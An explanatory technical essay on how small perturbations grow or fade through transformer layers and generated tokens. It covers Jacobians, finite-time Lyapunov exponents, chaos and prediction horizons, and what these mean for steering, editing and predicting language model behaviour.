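# Sensitivity to small perturbations in deep networks and what it means for control

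## What is a small perturbation, and what does it mean to control a network?

A deep neural network computes its output in layers, each of which works on the numbers the previous one produced. If one of those numbers changes slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers. It may shrink, leaving the output practically the same, or grow until the network gives a different answer. Mathematicians and physicists have long studied both outcomes in weather and fluids, and researchers now apply their tools to neural networks.

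People who build and study large language models would like to change a model's behaviour by adding something to its internal activity or altering some of its weights (the numbers that training sets). Either change is made partway through a long computation, and the remaining steps then run. If those steps magnify small changes unpredictably, it will be hard to get the intended behaviour. How serious this concern is depends on which changes grow, over which steps and by how much.

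### Layers and tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token, a list of up to several thousand numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from it and adds the update back:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the residual stream entering layer l, and f_l is everything the layer computes. Attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Normalization rescales the vector to a standard size before attention and before the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities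 for the next token.

A perturbation is a small change to an input, an activation or a weight, and its effect is the difference between the changed run and the unchanged one. If f_l did not respond to a perturbation, the perturbation would still pass to the next layer at full size, because the sum in the equation includes x_l itself.

The difference can grow along two sequences of steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats them as separate clocks, and *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls them vertical and horizontal trajectories. The vertical trajectory runs through the layers of a single forward pass. It has between 6 and about 100 steps by Farid's count, each layer has its own weights, and it stops after the last layer. The horizontal trajectory runs through the tokens of a generated text. The same network, with the same weights,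 runs again for every new token, on a text that now includes the last token it chose, and the number of steps is not fixed.

The sequence of layers is nested within the sequence of tokens, since each new token requires a complete pass through the layers. Attention also carries a perturbation from an early token to all later ones. But growth along one sequence does not imply growth along the other, so a claim that "language models amplify small changes" is hard to assess unless we know which sequence it refers to.

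### Jacobians and gains

A layer acts on small enough changes to its input approximately as a matrix, called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes when input number j changes. A perturbation δ entering the layer leaves it as approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. Because of the residual connection, each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f_l. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) analyses Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, in this way. The vector for one token in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian of one layer for that token has nearly 17 million entries.

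In practice, a perturbation counts as small if halving it also halves its effect. Jaca and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, by perturbing a token and following the difference through the layers. In the middle layers, the difference scaled as the starting size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is effectively proportional. Below a certain starting size, the pattern was lost in the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart.

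A Jacobian stretches perturbations in some directions more than in others. The gain in a given direction is the factor by which the Jacobian changes the length of a perturbation in that direction. The perturbations of length one form a sphere, which the Jacobian maps to an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the Jacobian's singular values, and the largest gain is the top singular value.

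Across several layers the Jacobians multiply, and their gains combine less simply than one might expect. Take a toy network whose state is two numbers, with two kinds of layer:

A = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]   and   B = [[0.5, 0], [0, 2]]

A and B both have a largest gain of 2. A doubles the first number and halves the second, and B does the reverse. Three layers of type A multiply to [[8, 0], [0, 0.125]], which has a largest gain of 8. If the middle layer is B instead, the product A·B·A is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]], which has a largest gain of only 2, because B shrinks the number that A stretches. The largest gain of a product cannot exceed the product of the largest gains, and the two are equal only if each layer's most stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. So even accurate per-layer gains give only an upper bound on the largest gain of the whole stack, and that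 bound may be very loose.

### Lyapunov exponents, and why depth allows only finite-time ones

The standard summary of growth over many steps is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic rate per step at which two nearby states separate. If a tiny difference has length |δ(0)| at the start and |δ(T)| after T steps, the exponent is the limit of

(1/T) · ln( |δ(T)| / |δ(0)| )

as T goes to infinity. A positive value means exponential growth, a negative one decay.

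Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) state in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the limit does not exist for a transformer's layers, because there are only finitely many of them. We can instead use the finite-time exponent, which keeps the same expression but fixes T at the number of layers and replaces the ratio with the top singular value of the whole product. The stack A·A·A has a finite-time exponent of ln(8)/3, about 0.69, and A·B·A has ln(2)/3, about 0.23.

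If a true exponent is positive, any difference, however tiny, eventually becomes large. A positive finite-time exponent does not guarantee this, so its size matters as much as its sign. Over 32 layers, an exponent of 0.1 per layer stretches a perturbation about 25-fold, while an exponent of 0.01 stretches it by a factor of 1.4, which few people would call sensitive.

The finite-time exponent also depends on the input. In the infinite-time limit, a classical theorem shows that the exponent is the same for practically every starting point, under suitable conditions. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed finite-time exponents for small fully connected classifiers and found that they varied widely across inputs. In narrow networks, large positive exponents formed ridges near the boundary between two classes. For handwritten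 digits, the exponents deep inside each class were very small or even negative. A single finite-time exponent reported for a model is therefore an average over the inputs chosen.

### Growth with small eigenvalues

Eigenvalues offer a shortcut for judging stability. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If every eigenvalue is below one in size, applying the matrix repeatedly will eventually shrink every perturbation.

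The catch is in the last three words. A normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are orthogonal, starts shrinking everything at once. For a non-normal matrix, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, perturbations can grow for a while even though all the eigenvalues are stable. A two-by-two case shows how:

J = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Each step shrinks both numbers by a tenth and adds ten times the second number's previous value to the first. A perturbation that starts as (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.9) after one step, (18, 0.81) after two and (24.3, 0.729) after three. The first number initially grows because the addition is larger than the loss. After n steps it is 10 · n · 0.9^(n−1), which peaks at 38.7 for n = 9 and n = 10 and then decays. A perturbation that starts as (1, 0) never grows.

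| Steps | Largest gain | Finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | +2.31 |
| 10 | 38.7 | +0.37 |
| 32 | 12.2 | +0.08 |
| 63 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.035 |
| limit | 0 | −0.105 |

Over 32 steps, this system has a positive measured exponent and a twelvefold gain, even though its eigenvalues correctly imply eventual decay. For a network with 32 layers, the 32-step measurement is the relevant one.

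The example is extreme, since its two eigenvectors have merged into one, but milder cases behave the same way. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) works through a milder case from training, gradient descent with momentum on a single parameter. The eigenvalues there have size 0.949, yet the first step can stretch a perturbation about fivefold, and the largest gain stays above one for roughly 30 steps.

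A transformer's layers differ from one another, so the eigenvalues of single layers don't guarantee even eventual decay. If layers with the matrix J alternate with layers that have its transpose, [[0.9, 0], [10, 0.9]], every layer still has eigenvalues of 0.9, but the product keeps growing, about a hundredfold with every pair. Non-normality also occurs in practice. Fernando and Guitchounts found the update part of the Jacobian to be non-normal at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For a stack of layers, the safe quantity to look at is the top singular value of the full product.

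### Three senses of control

"Control" covers several things that people want to do to a model, and sensitivity might affect each of them differently.

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector usually represents a behaviour or concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and is multiplied by a number that sets the steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the common form as a learned bias that does not change the model's parameters. Removing the vector therefore restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering is a separate form of model adaptation, alongside prompting and retraining, and presents it as useful mainly when a change should be targeted, temporary or interpretable.

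Weight editing changes a few weights directly to alter one fact or behaviour, and the change stays until someone reverses it. A small change ΔW in the weights of layer l shifts that layer's output by roughly the derivative of f_l with respect to W, times ΔW. This shift is a vector in the residual stream, and it affects later layers exactly as a steering vector of the same value would. However, the shift varies with the input, whereas a simple steering vector is constant. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) bases a steering method on this first-order equivalence and warns that it may not hold for large perturbations.

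The last sense of control is prediction, which means knowing what an intervention will do before making it. If δ is the change after layer l, the first-order forecast of the change in the final residual stream is the product of all later Jacobians applied to δ. This forecast relies on δ being small, and a steering vector strong enough to change behaviour may not be small. A developer can also steer a model successfully without being able to predict the effect, by trying twenty strengths and keeping the one that works.

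Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow stricter terms from control theory. An output is reachable if some setting of the control produces it from a given starting prompt. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. Calibration means that the output follows the control variable directly, as loudness follows a volume knob. Their experiments found that models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. Because these experiments mostly used prompts as the control, they provide little evidence about small perturbations, but the terms are still useful for describing them. For example, controllability fails when a steering vector works on most prompts but backfires on some, and calibration fails when the vector's effect jumps abruptly as its strength changes.

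### Average sensitivity, worst-case sensitivity and chaos

Suppose a layer acts on 4,096 numbers, stretching one direction 20-fold and shrinking all the others to 0.9 of their length. Its worst-case sensitivity is 20, but a perturbation in a random direction has almost no component along the stretched one and comes out at about 0.95 of its original length. Jaca and colleagues measure the worst case for the parts of a transformer by the top singular value, and the average by the mean squared stretching over random directions. A model can have low average sensitivity even when its worst-case sensitivity is high. Which measure matters for control depends on whether later layers stretch the direction of the intervention. People do not choose steering vectors at random, so the average over random directions may not describe their effect.

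An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed very slightly, along one of the sensitive directions, to make the network give a wrong answer. Storm and colleagues followed one such attack as it turned a handwritten 9 into a 4. They found that the finite-time exponent was small at first, rose towards the boundary between the two digits, and fell again beyond it.

Chaos is a stricter notion than either. A chaotic system is deterministic and bounded, never settles into repetition, and amplifies small differences exponentially on average. A standard example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Small differences double on average at each step, an exponent of about 0.69, but the values stay between 0 and 1 because the rule folds the interval back on itself as it stretches it. Doubling, x → 2x, has the same exponent but isn't chaotic, because its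 values grow without bound. The error also stays a fixed fraction of the value.

By this definition a stack of layers cannot be chaotic, whatever its gain, because it stops after a few dozen steps. The stack A·A·A above also has an exponent of 0.69, but it only multiplies a perturbation by eight. Generated text is a better candidate, because under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the process is deterministic and can run for thousands of steps. However, as Farid points out, the state is the whole text so far, which gets longer with every token and so can never return to an earlier state. A claim about whether generation repeats therefore has to refer to recent tokens. When a model samples its tokens at random, noise alone makes two runs from the same prompt drift apart, so their divergence is not evidence of chaos.

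## If a network were chaotic, what kind of control would be lost?

Suppose that nearby states of a model do separate exponentially, at a rate λ per step. An engineer adds a vector to the residual stream but knows the resulting state only to within some error δ, perhaps because of rounding. After t steps the error has grown to about δ · exp(λt). If the engineer can accept an error of at most Δ in the outcome, the forecast is good until the error reaches Δ, which happens at

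t* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

This t* is the prediction horizon. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues give the formula for chaotic systems in general and point out that the horizon depends mostly on λ, because δ and Δ enter only through a logarithm. Better measurement therefore extends the horizon only slightly. Farid gives the same formula for language models, with the tolerance set to one.

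### The horizon in layers and in tokens

An exponent of 0.1 per layer stretches a difference about 24.5-fold over 32 layers. At that rate, the horizon for a difference of δ = 0.0005, about one 16-bit rounding step, to grow to Δ = 0.1 is ln(200)/0.1, or about 53 layers. A 32-layer model ends 21 layers before that, so it doesn't need the 23 layers that ten times the precision would add.

Generated text has many more tokens than a network has layers. If the exponent were also 0.1 per token, the horizon would be 53 tokens, or two or three sentences. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic, with an error near 10^−16, would extend it to about 345 tokens. To forecast 2,000 tokens, the engineer would need a starting error of about 10^−88. So a growth rate that is harmless across layers could make a long answer impossible to forecast word for word.

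The exponent of 0.1 per token is only an illustration. Farid lists the exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured. If it were 0.01 per token, the horizon would be 530 tokens.

Even a measured exponent would give only a rough horizon. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, an encyclopedia article on weather forecasting, compares three systems in which errors double per step on average. In the first, the error doubles at every step; in the second, it stays constant half the time and quadruples the other half; in the third, it halves at nine steps out of ten and grows about half a million-fold at the other. All three have the same exponent, yet most short forecasts in the third system get better over time. Errors also tend to grow more slowly once they are no longer tiny. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces the constant λ with a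 rate that depends on the error's size, which usually gives a longer horizon than the simple formula.

### Who has argued that chaos limits AI

*Does the Butterfly Effect Sharply Limit AI's Power?* (Mind Matters, 2019) is an early popular version of the argument. AI systems work from digitized measurements of the world, and tiny variations in measurement can skew the results of a chaotic system. The article concludes that we cannot really explain or validate what AI systems produce.

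AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks themselves. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the group extends the point to weather and, more tentatively, to human brains. It mostly considers how well an advanced AI could predict people, and suggests that they may be harder to manipulate than some scenarios assume. If a model's behaviour is chaotic, its developers face the same limit in predicting what it will do.

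Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured rounding errors inside language models and found that the errors either die out in the early layers or grow rapidly. They call numerical stability a "fundamental constraint" on getting the same output from different hardware. They also offer this instability as an explanation for failures in systems of cooperating agents, though they experimented only on single models. Jaca and colleagues say that chaos may help explain controllability, as well as reproducibility and robustness.

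The argument that chaos would mean a loss of control is a serious one for exact reproduction. Extending it to steering requires inferring "we cannot get the effect we want" from "small differences grow", and that inference is weaker than it looks.

### Large gains and unreliable gains

Amplification by itself makes it possible to control the output with a smaller intervention. If the layers stretch a steering vector 24.5-fold, an engineer can shift the output by 1 by adding a vector of size 0.041. The layers also amplify the rounding error of 0.0005 to 0.012, which is about 1% of the intended shift. The error reaches 10% only near the horizon, where the gain is 200.

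This works if the engineer knows the gain and it is about the same for all the states the model will be in. The two rules from the previous section have the same exponent, but only the doubling rule meets this condition. Ten rounds of doubling, x → 2x, multiply any push by exactly 1,024, whatever the starting value. The chaotic rule, x → 4x(1 − x), has a slope of 4 − 8x, which is positive below one half and negative above it. After ten rounds, the curve that relates the final value to the starting value rises and falls in 1,024 alternating stretches, on average about a thousandth wide. The same push can therefore raise the result from one starting value and lower it from another a thousandth away. An engineer who doesn't know the starting value to within about a thousandth can't tell which of these the push will do, and a stronger push doesn't help.

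Islam and colleagues observed both kinds of gain in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the size of the perturbation. When they perturbed the input embedding by 0.1, the response broadly followed the Jacobian, and perturbations along the directions with the largest singular values grew most. At 10^−10, perturbations grew by similar amounts even along directions with very different singular values. In a sweep of steps this small, most left the final hidden state unchanged, but a few made it jump, so the median response per unit of input was zero while the mean was in the millions.

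Those values in the millions come from dividing by a very small step. The reported drift over a whole sweep was between 0.0001 and 0.015, depending on the set of prompts. Averaging also revealed a stable gain beneath the noise. A single run gave an estimate above 900, but the average of 100 runs with a little added noise was about 600, close to the Jacobian's top singular value of 615.

Steering vectors are far larger than 10^−10, so this erratic range probably matters to them mainly when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and varied the input by up to 10^−8. About 16% of neighbouring points on their grid had different top tokens. This is a real loss of predictability, but they had made the situation as delicate as possible.

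### Holding a chaotic system with small corrections

So far the engineer has acted once and then waited. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that a controller who keeps acting can hold a chaotic system near a periodic orbit with small adjustments. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. A state exactly on one would stay there, but the slightest error carries it away. The controller picks one of these orbits and waits until the system passes close to it, then measures the state at each pass and slightly adjusts one parameter so that the next state lands on a path leading back to the orbit.

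The rule x → r · x(1 − x) with r = 4 shows the idea in one dimension. The value 0.75 maps to itself, but any error around it doubles at each step. If the state is 0.749, the next one is 0.752, and after about eight steps the error is roughly a quarter of the whole interval. Lowering r to 3.989 for a single step, a change of 0.3%, sends the state to 0.75 instead. Some error remains because nobody can measure the state perfectly, but it doubles only once before the next correction. The controller therefore needs a prediction horizon longer than the time between corrections, not a forecast of the whole run.

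Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. When they limited the corrections more tightly, they had to wait longer for the system to come close enough to the target orbit. Added noise sometimes knocked the state off that orbit, and it then wandered until they regained control. Ott and colleagues argue that chaos "can be a great advantage" to a controller. Small adjustments change a stable cycle only slightly, but they can move a chaotic system to any of many different orbits. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used the same sensitivity to direct a system rapidly to a chosen state, even with noise. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems of higher dimension.

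However, the method requires the controller to observe the state at every step and know how it responds locally to small changes. The controller can also hold the system only on orbits that already exist, and the behaviour a developer wants may not be one of them. Ordinary activation steering doesn't use feedback, since it adds the same vector regardless of what the model is writing, but researchers have started to build feedback controllers for language models.

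A critic of the pinball argument, commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, similarly argues that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. AI Impacts itself accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their inputs daily. Some systems can be controlled without measurements. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which a fast vibration can hold upright by removing the instability.

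### One text, or the statistics of many

Physicists have had the same argument about linear response theory, which calculates how a material responds on average to a small force, for example how much current an electric field drives through a wire. Van Kampen objected to the theory in 1971. As *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) explains, the linear approximation for a single particle's path fails at the prediction horizon, when a small perturbation has grown to the typical size of the fluctuations. *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems* reports van Kampen's estimate that the theory should hold for electrons in a conductor only up to about 10^−18 volts per centimetre. In practice, it works at vastly stronger fields.

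The estimate goes wrong because it follows single paths, while a current is an average over very many. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* proves that, for a particle bouncing among fixed round obstacles, the average current is proportional to the field when the field is weak, even though nearby paths separate exponentially. The physicist Kubo suggested that chaos helps, because unstable paths mix thoroughly and the mixing makes the overall distribution stable. Proportionality isn't guaranteed, though. *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems* cites simulations of the same kind of system in which it was hard to tell how far the linear range extended, or whether one existed.

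*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) draws the corresponding distinction for the atmosphere, between forecasting the sequence of weather and forecasting how the statistics of weather would shift if carbon dioxide doubled. In the models Lorenz reviewed, errors in forecasting the sequence generally doubled every two to four days, which suggested an absolute limit of a few weeks. Forecasting the shift in statistics does not require getting the sequence right. The climate blog RealClimate gives the example that nobody can forecast the temperature in Swindon at 9am on 23 July 2050, but the average UK temperature that year will be much higher in July than in January.

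A developer who adds a refusal vector usually wants to know what share of harmful requests the steered model will refuse. Like a question about climate, this concerns overall behavior, so the exact wording of each refusal may be unpredictable without affecting the answer.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found a similar split inside a language model. He fed the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B the average of its possible next tokens instead of a single chosen token, and kept the window of text fixed. This loop either settled into repetition or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and the steering strength. Changing only how requests were grouped into batches, which alters the rounding, changed the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 periodic ones. Even so, Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long the loop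 would linger near a repeating pattern that had just ceased to exist. In 42 of 48 tests, the forecast was right to within one iteration of a simplified map of the loop. The numbers don't carry over to ordinary generation, which is a different system because its text grows, but the results show that exact text and larger-scale behaviour can differ sharply in how predictable they are.

Accurate statistics may not be enough for control. Lorenz noted that some systems have more than one possible climate, and which one prevails may depend on chance. If a steered model can fall into either of two lasting modes, an average over both won't describe its behavior in either. A developer may also know exactly how often a model takes a disastrous action, say once in a million runs, without knowing which run to stop.

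### What a real limit would require

Growth along the generated text could by itself put the exact wording of a long answer beyond prediction. For chaos to defeat an intervention aimed at the model's behaviour, more would have to be true:

- Differences grow by a large factor over the steps that remain after the intervention.
- The growth happens along the relevant sequence. An intervention meant to change only the next token has the remaining layers to pass through, while one meant to shape a long answer also has to survive thousands of tokens.
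- The growth acts in the relevant direction. The network has to stretch the intervention, or the errors in it, in a way that reaches the behaviour in question.
- The effect goes beyond the range of linear response, so that the gain changes sign or size between states that the engineer cannot tell apart. If the aim is a shift in statistics, the average response has to become irregular too.
- Nobody corrects the intervention as it unfolds, or the corrections come further apart than the prediction horizon.

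## What makes signals grow or fade in an untrained network?

It is hard to tell from a trained model's weights how much its layers will stretch a perturbation. For an untrained network, the calculation is short because the weights are random numbers whose typical size the engineer has chosen. Researchers developed the theory behind this calculation to explain why very deep networks often failed to learn. It also shows where amplification comes from and which parts of a transformer limit it.

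### The average response of a wide random network

The simplest case is a fully connected network without residual connections. Each layer applies a nonlinear function φ to the numbers it receives, multiplies them by a matrix W_l and adds a vector of biases b_l:

h_l = W_l φ(h_(l−1)) + b_l

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, drew each weight from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of values per layer. The biases had variance σ_b². Every number in h_l is then a sum of many independent random terms. In a wide layer such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the individual weights are, so one quantity describes the whole layer: the mean square of its numbers, q_l. This simplification is known as mean-field theory. From one layer to the next,

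q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_(l−1) · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. For tanh, a function that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, q settles at a fixed point q*, often within four layers.

Now add a small perturbation u to the input of a layer. Output number i changes by the sum over j of W_ij · φ'(h_j) · u_j, where φ' is the slope of φ. When we square this sum and average over the weights, the cross terms vanish, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. What remains is σ_w²/N times the sum of φ'(h_j)² · u_j². There are N outputs, which cancels the 1/N. So for a perturbation in a random direction, each layer multiplies the squared length by an average of

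χ = σ_w² · E[φ'(√q* · z)²]

and L layers multiply it by χ^L. Larger weights raise χ. Saturation lowers it, because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs and its slope there is close to zero.

Since χ refers to squared lengths, the corresponding Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of χ. The formula assumes infinitely wide layers, but this matters little in practice. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports an exponent close to the infinite-width value for layers only 50 numbers wide.

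### Order, chaos and the edge between them

If χ is below one, any two inputs grow more alike from layer to layer until the network gives nearly the same output for both. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above one, nearby inputs separate until their similarity settles at a lower level. The boundary between the two phases, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos.

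Poole and colleagues call the chaos in their tanh networks transient because the networks have a finite number of layers, but these networks do fold as well as stretch. The chaotic networks turned a circle of inputs into a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. The gain along such a curve is as unreliable as the gain of the rule x → 4x(1 − x).

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) connected χ to training. In the ordered phase, the remaining difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 100 for χ = 0.99, and infinite at the edge. Training sends an error signal backwards through the same Jacobians, transposed, so the squared size of the gradient also changes by a factor of χ per layer, vanishing in the ordered phase and exploding in the chaotic one.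 In experiments on the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks learned only if they were not much deeper than this scale, so a very deep network of this kind has to start near the edge.

Even a little dropout, a training method that switches off random units, removes the boundary between growing and fading signals. Two copies of the same input then pass through different sets of units and become less alike, and no choice of weights preserves their similarity to unlimited depth.

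### Fifty layers of ReLU

ReLU, another common nonlinearity, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is one for half of the inputs and zero for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2 for any value of q.

| σ_w² | χ | Squared gain over 50 layers | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 | 10.8 |

Changing the variance of the weights by a tenth in either direction therefore makes the difference between losing a perturbation and stretching it elevenfold.

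However, without biases a ReLU network multiplies the squared length of the signal itself by the same χ. A perturbation that starts at 1% of the signal still averages about 1% after 50 layers, as in the doubling rule x → 2x. A tanh network limits the size of its signal, so a perturbation that keeps growing must become a larger share of it.

χ is also only an average over directions, and perturbations in some directions can grow much more. In a wide linear network with χ = 1, the root-mean-square gain over 50 layers is 1, but the largest gain is about 12, by a standard result on products of random matrices.

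### What residual connections change

If the weights in the update branch of a residual layer are random, the branch's response to a perturbation is uncorrelated with the copy that passes straight through, so their squared lengths add. Each layer then multiplies the perturbation's squared length by 1 + χ_f, where χ_f is the squared gain of the branch alone. This factor is never below one, so on average a random residual network cannot shrink a perturbation.

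How fast the perturbation grows depends on whether χ_f falls with depth. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) calculated this growth for several nonlinearities in *Mean Field Residual Networks*. A tanh branch can add only a limited amount at each layer, so the mean square of the signal rises in proportion to the layer number l. As the signal grows, tanh saturates for more of its inputs, and χ_f falls as 1/√l. Summing these terms over L layers gives a squared gain of roughly exp(c√L), where the constant c depends on the weights. This stretched-exponential growth is slower than exponential but faster than any power of L.

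ReLU does not saturate, so residual connections alone don't limit the signal's growth. In one setting, the growth factor was about 2.27 per layer, and the numbers overflowed the computer's range after around 100 layers. Again, the signal and the perturbation grew together, and the angle between two inputs slowly shrank.

For all these residual networks, Yang and Schoenholz found that the similarity between two inputs approaches its limit as a power of depth, rather than exponentially as in plain tanh networks. A residual network can therefore stay near the edge of chaos for many layers without fine tuning. Among the residual networks they trained on MNIST, the best tanh networks limited gradient growth, while the best ReLU networks started with nearly as much growth as the computer could represent. Some amplification seems to have helped the ReLU networks tell images apart, so a designer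 who wants accuracy won't necessarily choose the smallest gain.

### Why normalization inside the branch slows growth

Most large language models use pre-LayerNorm, in which normalization acts on the input to each branch and leaves the residual stream itself alone:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(LayerNorm(x_l))

LayerNorm divides the vector by its typical size, √q, and so divides a small perturbation by √q too. The branch then contributes b/q to the squared gain, where b depends on the weights. Because the branch always receives an input of standard size, it adds roughly the same amount a to the mean square of the stream at every layer, and q is about a · l. The factor per layer is therefore

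1 + c/l, with c = b/a

and the product over L layers grows only as L^c. For c = 1 we can check this by hand: 2 · (3/2) · (4/3) · … · (L+1)/L equals L + 1. Fifty layers give a squared gain of 51, and a hundred give 101. In the plain ReLU network with χ = 1.1, the same doubling of depth takes the squared gain from 117 to nearly 14,000.

Most of this growth happens early. A perturbation that enters at layer m reaches layer L with a squared gain of about (L/m)^c. If c = 1, a vector added halfway up the stack doubles in squared length by the end, so its length grows by a factor of about 1.4. A random network of this design is therefore unlikely to amplify perturbations enough to defeat an intervention.

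### What attention adds

The calculations so far follow one vector. In a transformer, attention also averages the vectors of different tokens, which makes them more alike. In a network made only of attention layers, all tokens converge on the same vector extremely fast. This is called rank collapse because the matrix whose rows are the token vectors is left with only one independent direction.

*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens as particles that move from layer to layer. All token vectors start with the same length, and every pair has the same angle between them. Random layers preserve this symmetry on average, so the shared length and angle are enough to describe the whole text. Attention draws the particles together, while an MLP with large enough weights drives them apart. In one 16-layer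 example, the tokens collapsed onto a line when the MLP weight scale σ_w was below about 2. At σ_w = 5, they spread out until every pair had the same nonzero angle between them.

They derive two Lyapunov exponents. The angle exponent is the rate at which two nearly aligned tokens separate or converge. The gradient exponent is the rate at which the squared size of the whole stack's Jacobian grows with depth. In a plain fully connected network both change sign at χ = 1, but in a transformer they change sign at different settings. For example, in one range of weights, tokens collapse onto one another while gradients explode. The gradient exponent is the relevant one for control because it describes the difference between a changed run and an unchanged one, whereas the angle exponent compares two tokens within the same run.

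To test the theory, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to classify photographs of food, starting from many different settings. The final test loss was low only when both exponents had started near zero. The researchers weakened the residual connection slightly at each layer, which keeps the tokens at a steady size, so their exponents describe exponential growth. Standard transformers leave the connection at full strength, so the residual stream grows and the 1 + c/l argument applies instead.

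### Two ways for attention to fail

Cowsik and colleagues use an approximation of the attention weights that is inaccurate when a few tokens receive most of the attention. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) avoids this approximation by treating attention as a random energy model, a simple system from statistical physics. The resulting solution is exact in the limit of very long texts.

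Attention gives each of T tokens a score, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For a rough argument, suppose that the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation β · √(ln T), where β sets the scale of the initial query and key weights that produce them. The highest score is then about √2 · β · ln T, so its exponential is about T^(√2·β). The expected sum of the exponentials is T^(1+β²/2). The exponent 1 + β²/2 exceeds √2·β by (1 − β/√2)², which is zero at β = √2.

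Below the critical value, even the highest score contributes a negligible share of the sum, and attention is close to a plain average over all tokens. Above it, the expected sum is misleading because it includes enormous scores that almost never occur in a text of T tokens. In practice, a few tokens take most of the weight. For tokens that resemble one another, the critical value is higher than √2.

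On either side of the critical value, something can go wrong:

- **Rank collapse.** Below it, every token receives nearly the same average, and the differences between tokens disappear. Residual connections prevent this if they are strong enough, and deeper networks need stronger ones.
- **Entropy collapse.** Above it, each token takes its information from a handful of others that the random initial weights happened to pick out. At twice the critical value, the attention is about as concentrated as if two tokens shared all of it. Residual connections can't repair this.

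For a text of 1,024 tokens, the critical standard deviation of the scores is about 3.7. The transition is sharp only for infinitely long texts, so for finite texts Giorlandino and Goldt expect a gradual change that begins at about half the critical value. They tested the predictions by training 60-layer models, similar to the early language model BERT, on simple short stories. The models learned when they started with small query and key weights and strong residual connections, but not when they started in either collapse regime.

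These regimes also determine how far a change to one token spreads. Under near-uniform attention, the change reaches every other token with a weight of about 1/T. Under concentrated attention, a change to one of the dominant tokens reaches the others at a substantial fraction of its original size, while a change to most other tokens hardly spreads.

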